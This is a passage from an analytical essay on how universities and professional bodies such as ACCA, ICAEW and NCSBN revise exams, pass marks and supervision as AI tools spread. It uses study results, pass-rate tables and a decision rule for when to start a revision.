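Gui's argument is conceptual, and he or she has no data on how much academic writing has changed. Measuring the change would require a practice analysis of student work, covering the uses of AI that teachers permit. Even without this data, the distinction is useful in other subjects. A lecturer in formal methods could be grading the ability to write a specification alone, the ability to get a correct one with a model's help, or general skill in directing AI, and should state which of these the mark measures.

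Construct drift is also easy to claim too soon, because professionals who stop doing a task by hand may still need to understand it.

### The case for unaided tests of fundamentals

Supporters of supervised examinations without AI start from the premise that people must understand work to supervise it. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, expects engineers to spend much of their time directing and checking AI, and argues that universities must preserve foundational understanding because "supervision without comprehension is vacuous". Older research on automation supports this argument. When machines take over routine work, the human supervisor steps in mainly when something unfamiliar goes wrong, which demands more skill than the routine work did.

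Students also don't reliably pick up that understanding while they work with AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with it did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse on a later examination without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI to learn it also scored 17 percent lower on a test without AI, and they didn't save a significant amount of time.

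The results are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports another trial, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The students who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. Because students chose how to use the assistant, the comparison doesn't prove that the method caused the difference, but it is consistent with the developers' trial, in which the lowest scorers had delegated the work.

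Lasting loss of skill is harder to demonstrate. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments do not establish it, and cites two longer studies that suggest it but did not use random assignment. One followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores and lowered their closed-book examination scores. In the other, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies performed without AI before their hospitals introduced it, and in 22.4 percent of those performed without it afterwards.

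This evidence strongly supports including some unaided test. Marks for AI-assisted work can rise while unaided ability falls, and a university that collects only assisted work would not detect the decline. The evidence is weaker for the claim that people who do well without AI are better at checking AI output. The Porto student who failed to recognise a correct answer is consistent with that claim, but is only one case. Peh and colleagues cite a study which found that ability with AI is a distinct trait from ability without it, so an unaided examination can't replace an assisted one.

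The reason for having the unaided test should determine what is in it. If students need fundamentals to check a model's work, they should have to check some in the examination. For example, they could read a sorting specification that an empty list would satisfy and identify what is missing. Some of the specifications should be correct, as Peh and colleagues recommend for checking tasks, because otherwise a student could get full marks by objecting to everything. Students should still write a few short specifications from scratch, since it is hard to notice a missing condition if they have never had to think of one.

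A supervised test can be an interview instead of a written paper. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory programming course that allowed AI on assignments in autumn 2025 but required students to explain their code to a teaching assistant every week. Students pasted in much more code than the year before, yet average scores on the written examinations did not change significantly. The course changed its teaching method at the same time, so the interviews may not fully explain this result.

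Some teachers and students have had second thoughts after their courses removed the check. *The Conversational Exam* (2026) came out of an engineering computing course where attendance, satisfaction and learning slumped after the teacher embraced AI. In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), a lecturer who had dropped examinations reports that students soon argued for bringing some of them back.

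The pass rule then decides how much the unaided part counts. At Sydney, a supervised written examination without AI is worth 30 percent of the mark, and students must score at least 30 percent on it to pass the course. That is a conjunctive rule with a very low bar. A student who gets exactly 30 percent on the examination and 90 percent on everything else finishes with

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 90 = 72 percent,

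a comfortable pass for someone who missed more than two-thirds of the marks available without AI. If the purpose of the examination is to make sure that graduates can check a model's work, the hurdle should probably be higher. A panel could set it by the Angoff method, but its members would have to picture a new kind of borderline candidate, a student who knows just enough to catch the mistakes that matter.

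## How professional bodies time a revision

A professional body has to warn candidates, teachers and test centres well before it revises an assessment, whereas a lecturer can rewrite an assignment between terms. The *lead time* is the time between the decision to revise an assessment and the first use of the revised version. It may be a few months if only the exam's location changes, or years if its content changes. The longer the lead time, the more the body has to rely on a forecast of what AI will be able to do when the revision takes effect.

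### ACCA's return to test centres

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has more than 500,000 students worldwide. During the Covid-19 pandemic it began letting them sit exams at home while invigilators watched remotely. In November 2025 it announced that this would largely end. According to ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams*, it stopped selling most remote places for on-demand exams on November 4, and moved the exams it holds in fixed sessions to test centres from March 2026, a lead time of about four months. ACCA could act quickly because most students already used its centres, which cover more than 90 countries.

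Students in countries without a centre may still sit exams remotely, and the Professional Diploma in Sustainability remains available remotely everywhere. Students who had already bought remote on-demand places could use them until they expired. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a law firm's summary, also lists medical needs as an exception. But ACCA says in its own notice that it will support students with disabilities and injuries inside its centres.

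The notice cites the security of remote exams "as technology evolves" and does not mention AI. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, was more specific in an interview with the Financial Times. The newspaper ran the story about seven weeks after PQ magazine first reported it, according to PQ's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025). City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes Brand as saying that cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than the safeguards, and that AI had pushed the problem to a "tipping point". ACCA does not appear to have published figures on how many remote candidates cheated, so outsiders have to take her account largely on trust.

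Students who lived far from a centre objected. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* (2025) reported complaints that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student described a 280-mile round trip. In *Withdrawal of remote exams*, on a student forum, maggie8215 (2025) complained of having to use a whole day's holiday instead of three hours. Other students suspected a lot of cheating in remote exams and blamed the cheats for the change.

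VICTVS (2026), a company that sells remote invigilation, pointed out that ACCA's exception depends on the country, although many people in countries with exam centres live far from one. This criticism is fair, and ACCA could have addressed it by basing the exception on travel time. The company also argued that ending remote exams only moves the cheating elsewhere. That argument is weaker, because consulting a language model is much harder in an exam hall than at home, even though people can cheat in both.

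### Pass rates before and after

Some students told PQ magazine that they would watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. The fairest comparison is between the same month in different years, so the table shows pass rates for September 2025 (ACCA, 2025) and September 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *ACCA releases September 2026 exam results*). It also includes the first two sessions after the change, March 2026 (ACCA, 2026) and June 2026 (ACCA, 2026). All figures are percentages.

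| Paper | Sept. 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 55 | 53 | 55 | 54 |
| Financial Reporting | 48 | 50 | 52 | 49 |
| Performance Management | 43 | 45 | 41 | 42 |
| Financial Management | 46 | 50 | 48 | 47 |
| Audit and Assurance | 46 | 43 | 47 | 45 |
| Strategic Business Leader | 51 | 52 | 51 | 53 |
| Strategic Business Reporting | 48 | 50 | 47 | 50 |
| Advanced Audit and Assurance | 40 | 42 | 39 | 42 |
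| Advanced Financial Management | 44 | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Advanced Performance Management | 40 | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Advanced Taxation | 53 | 50 | 47 | 53 |
| **Simple average** | **46.7** | **47.2** | **46.9** | **47.5** |

Pass rates did not fall. Between the two Septembers they rose on seven papers, fell on three and stayed the same on one. It would be wrong to conclude that hardly anyone had been cheating, though, because too few candidates sat remotely for their results to move the average much. ACCA (2024) reported that 2,243 of 33,403 on-demand exams in March 2024 were remote, or 6.7 percent. Suppose that the share was similar in the session exams, and that remote candidates had been passing 10 percentage points more often than they would have in a centre. Ending remote exams would then lower the overall pass rate by

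0.067 × 10 ≈ 0.7 points,

which is less than the ordinary variation between sessions. Audit and Assurance, for example, went from 43 to 47 percent between March and June with no change in the rules.

Entries were also 4 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and 7 percent higher in June 2026 than the 111,639 that ACCA (2025) reported for June 2025. So there was no widespread withdrawal, but many students in Cornwall could have given up without noticeably changing the worldwide total.

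ACCA could find out much more from its own records. It could compare the change in results among students who sat remotely before March 2026 and then moved to a centre with the change among similar students who had always used centres. A larger fall among the former remote candidates would suggest that some had been cheating, though a few might do worse because of a long journey.

### Why ICAEW kept remote exams

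The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) faces a similar threat but still lets students choose between a centre and a remote exam at every level. ICAEW says that reports of misconduct in exams and assessments have increased since 2023. Its *Exam centre versus remote invigilation* (2026), published in July, defends the remote option for first-level exams as more accessible and notes that remote candidates can often get a place for the same or next day.

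ICAEW relies on heavier monitoring instead. At the two higher levels, a webcam films the candidate from the front, a phone films from the side, and software records the screen. These candidates may leave the room once for up to five minutes, while first-level candidates must stay in view throughout. Kingsley Napley reports that the Association of Taxation Technicians has also kept online exams, with webcam monitoring and an explicit ban on AI tools.

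ICAEW says that an assessment committee monitors results from remote and in-person exams and that they are "comparable". This suggests that differences in computers and rooms don't put candidates at an unfair disadvantage, but it is weaker evidence about cheating. If 5 percent of remote candidates cheated, and cheating raised their chance of passing from 50 to 100 percent, the remote pass rate would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. Candidates also choose where to sit the exam, so a weaker remote group could match the in-person average by cheating.

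The two bodies may weigh the risk of cheating against students' travel differently. ACCA has accepted longer journeys to reduce a risk it has not publicly quantified, while ICAEW tolerates some of that risk so that its students can avoid the travel. Both would benefit from an experiment in which volunteers try to use a current model during a mock remote exam, under the real monitoring, and the body counts how many the invigilators catch.

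### ACCA's new syllabus

ACCA is also revising the content of its qualification, for a different reason and on a different timetable. It announced the redesign in June 2025 and says it will introduce the changes from mid-2027, a lead time of about two years. According to ACCA's own magazine, AB, the plan followed consultation with members, employers, learning providers and representatives of Generation Z.

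According to PQ magazine's *ACCA qualification redefined*, the new papers include Performance with Data Analysis, and there will be a separate data science exam. The Accountant reports that the overhaul, the first in a decade, gives more emphasis to AI, and that Brand wants real-time simulations in which students apply professional scepticism. Moving an old paper to a supervised hall would achieve none of this, though a new syllabus alone would not stop somebody from secretly using an AI model at home.

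Much of the two years is notice for teachers and publishers. ACCA planned to release syllabuses and specimen papers for the lower levels from late 2025 and for the higher levels from early 2026, which gives them more than a year to prepare. If ACCA had delayed its new supervision rules until the syllabus was ready, remote exams would have continued for at least another year.

### From working nurses to a test plan

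The American nursing examination follows a fixed calendar instead. Nurses in the United States and Canada take the NCLEX to qualify, and Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?* puts the number who took the version for registered nurses in 2025 at nearly 330,000. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) runs it on a three-year cycle, which NCSBN's *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan* sets out:

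| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April, year 1 | NCSBN surveys newly licensed nurses |
| October, year 1 | A committee drafts the test plan |
| January, year 2 | Nursing regulators comment on the draft |
| August, year 2 | The regulators' delegates vote on it |
| September, year 2 | A panel of experts considers the passing standard |
| December, year 2 | NCSBN's board approves the passing standard |
| April, year 3 | The new plan and passing standard take effect |

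(What NCSBN calls the "passing standard" is a passing score in Kane's terms.)

The survey in the first row is a practice analysis. NCSBN's *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) describes the latest one for registered nurses. Staff first interviewed nursing leaders about trends and likely changes. A panel of ten nurses then collected work logs from new nurses and used these and other documents to write a list of 149 activities. NCSBN divided the list among six versions of the survey, so that nobody had to rate more than 25 activities, and sent the survey to 23,747 people who had recently passed the exam.

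The nurses said whether each activity applied where they worked, how often they did it, how important it was for patients' safety and how much clinical judgment it needed. NCSBN uses the results to decide whether to change the test plan, which governs how the exam's questions are distributed across areas of nursing. Asking about both frequency and importance matters because a mistake in an activity that nurses rarely perform may still be dangerous.

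Only 16.5 percent of the surveys produced usable answers, or about 650 for each activity. NCSBN checked for bias by surveying some of the people who had not replied, and they gave similar ratings. The ratings were consistent, with a reliability of 0.92, but that does not show whether the list of activities was complete. The interviews with leaders are a better safeguard against missing activities.

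NCSBN reviews the NCLEX passing standard every three years but does not have to change it. Kaplan's *NCLEX Pass Rates 2026* (2026), from a company that prepares candidates for the test, reports that the standard stays the same under the test plan that took effect in April 2026.

A three-year cycle is much shorter than the seven to ten years that Margolis and colleagues recommend, but it can still be slow to catch a sudden change. NCSBN carried out its survey in April and May 2024, and NCSBN's *Test Plans* gives the resulting plan's last day as March 31, 2029, when the survey will be almost five years old. If AI changed nurses' work in June 2024, the next regular survey would record the change in 2027 and the exam would reflect it in 2029, unless NCSBN conducted a special review.

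Revising an exam to test a new kind of skill can take even longer. In a special study in 2013 and 2014, NCSBN found that new nurses were making increasingly complex decisions. After several years of research, it launched a redesigned exam in April 2023, about nine years after the study, to measure clinical judgment better.

### What the testing Standards require

NCSBN chose its own revision schedule. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidelines from three American associations of researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, set no fixed interval between revisions. The 2014 edition makes test developers responsible for monitoring changes in the field a test covers. They must amend, revise or withdraw the test if those changes could make its scores less valid, but they need not replace a useful test just because it is old.

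Under this rule, a professional body therefore revises a test when the work or the use of the test changes, and a model's high score is only a reason to check whether either has changed.

AI barely appears in the nursing evidence so far. The executive summary of the 2024 analysis covers the survey's methods, the nurses' workplaces and the main ratings, and does not mention AI. Other professions may have asked about AI in more detail, but ACCA's announcements cite consultation about its redesign, not a survey of tasks.

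Nurses may have been using AI even though it wasn't mentioned. A survey that measures only how often a task is done and how important it is can miss AI use, even if every answer is accurate. A nurse who used to write patient notes and now corrects a model's drafts could give "documents care" the same ratings as before, although the skill needed has changed from writing to spotting errors. Practice analyses should therefore record which tasks people do with AI. They should also record how often the tool is unavailable, since that affects how much unaided skill a beginner still needs.

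### A rule for when to begin

A professional body may start a revision too late if it waits for a practice analysis to confirm a change, but it will waste money and confuse its candidates if it reacts to every new model. The following example shows how a simple rule from decision theory can balance these two risks, though neither ACCA nor NCSBN is known to use it.

The body first chooses a threshold of AI ability that would make the present exam unsuitable. It then estimates the lead time, and the probability *p* that a model will cross the threshold before a revision begun today could take effect. The probability can come from experts or from a trend in earlier scores. Finally, the body estimates two costs:

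- C_early is the cost of beginning a revision that turns out to be premature, such as needless travel, retraining and new textbooks.
- C_late is the cost of having waited when a model does cross the threshold, such as licences for people who did not earn them.

Beginning now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_early, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_late. Beginning is cheaper when

p > C_early / (C_early + C_late).

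If being late is four times as bad as being early, the right-hand side is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. The body should begin even though there is probably still enough time, because being late, though less likely, would be much worse.

Suppose a forecast puts the most likely crossing date 30 months from now, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of nine months. The lead time then decides what the body should do today:

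| Lead time | Chance of crossing before a revision takes effect | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.2% | Wait |
| 12 months | 2% | Wait |
| 18 months | 9% | Wait |
| 24 months | 25% | Begin |
| 36 months | 75% | Begin |

On the same forecast, a body that needs two years, as ACCA does for its syllabus, should start at once, while one that needs only four months, as ACCA did for its change of conditions, can wait and collect more evidence. Even if the most likely date of a crossing were only 12 months away, the chance of one within four months would be about 19 percent, which is just low enough to wait.

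The same numbers can give a starting date. This forecast gives a 20 percent chance that a model crosses the threshold within about 22 months. Subtracting each revision's lead time from 22 months puts the start of the four-month revision about 18 months from now and the start of the two-year revision nearly two months ago. The body should repeat the calculation whenever the forecast changes, which for AI may be several times a year.

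The cost ratio matters as much as the forecast. If the late cost were only twice the early cost, the threshold would be 33 percent and the two-year revision could wait. If the late cost were eight times the early cost, the threshold would be 11 percent. Nobody has measured this ratio for a professional exam. If plausible ratios lead to different decisions, the body's members should debate the costs before paying for a better forecast.

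The rule also simplifies the effect of a late revision. If a model crosses the threshold one year into a two-year revision, the old exam is exposed for a year even though the body began promptly. C_late should therefore include only the harm that beginning now, rather than at the next review, would prevent. That is up to one year of extra exposure for a body that reviews its exam annually, and up to three years for one that reviews it every three years.

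The body can reduce the risk more cheaply by shortening the lead time. It can write and try out replacement questions before it decides to use them, reserve seats in test centres, and tell candidates in advance which findings would trigger a change. The body pays for this preparation even if no model crosses the threshold, but it usually costs much less than a full revision. In the example, cutting the lead time from 24 months to 18 would let the body wait four months before deciding, instead of having to decide immediately.

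Choosing the threshold is harder than the arithmetic. For changes to supervision, a good threshold would be that candidates who secretly use a model score at least 10 points higher under the monitoring actually in place. For changes to content, it might be that most new practitioners hand a task to AI and spend their time checking the result. "A model passes the exam" is a poor threshold because models passed many exams years ago.

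### Which finding supports which change

The rule says when to begin but not what to revise. That depends on what the evidence has found:

| Change | Finding that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Supervision | Candidates gain from hidden AI, and the present safeguards don't stop them |
| Weights | AI is allowed and makes some criteria easy for everyone, while others that matter still separate candidates |
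| Content | A practice analysis finds that beginners have stopped doing a task, do it differently or have taken on a new one |
| Pass mark | Beginners need more or less skill to work safely than the present mark represents |
| Retirement | Scores no longer serve the test's purpose, and no change of conditions, weights or content would fix that at a reasonable cost |

ACCA's return to test centres is an example of the first kind of change, and the Sydney rubric that gave more credit for integration is an example of the second. ACCA's new syllabus is an example of the third, though a survey of what new accountants do would support it better than consultation alone. Anthropic's first hiring test comes closest to the last kind, because Hume no longer wanted to select people for the skill it measured.

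A finding can also rule out a change that looks obvious, such as dropping a task because AI does it well. If beginners still have to check the AI's work, the exam should keep the task in some form, just as university courses should keep some unaided work.

### Why a model's pass does not raise the human pass mark

The pass mark represents the least skill with which a beginner can practise safely, so a model's success on an exam is not a reason to raise it, though that may seem the most direct response. If software scores 85 on an accounting exam with a pass mark of 60, its score doesn't mean that clients need more skilled accountants than they did the year before.

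Raising the pass mark to stay ahead of models would keep many competent people out of the profession. Suppose the scores of 1,000 honest candidates are normally distributed, with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10. About 690 of them would pass if the pass mark were 60, but only about 23 would if it were 85. The public would lose the services of the other 667, who are as competent as before.

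The higher mark would not stop cheating either. A candidate who secretly copied the model's answers would still reach 85, while nearly all honest candidates would fail, so cheating would become more tempting. The next model might score 95, and the body would have to raise the mark again.

A stronger argument for a higher mark is that a licence should require more than AI can offer, because clients will soon need people only for work that AI can't do. Jobs may well change in this way, and employers can respond by hiring fewer beginners or choosing them differently. But a licence exists to protect the public, so a shortage of jobs for beginners is not a reason to fail more of them. The Standards also say that the passing score should depend on the knowledge and skill the occupation requires, and that nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass.

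The passing mark can still change if AI has changed what beginners do. New accountants who mostly review a model's work may need to recognise rarer errors than earlier beginners, who prepared simple accounts themselves. A practice analysis would have to establish that, and a panel would then describe the new minimally competent candidate and rate the questions again. The panel might recommend a higher mark, or a lower one on tasks where a reliable tool now catches the harmful mistakes that weak beginners make.
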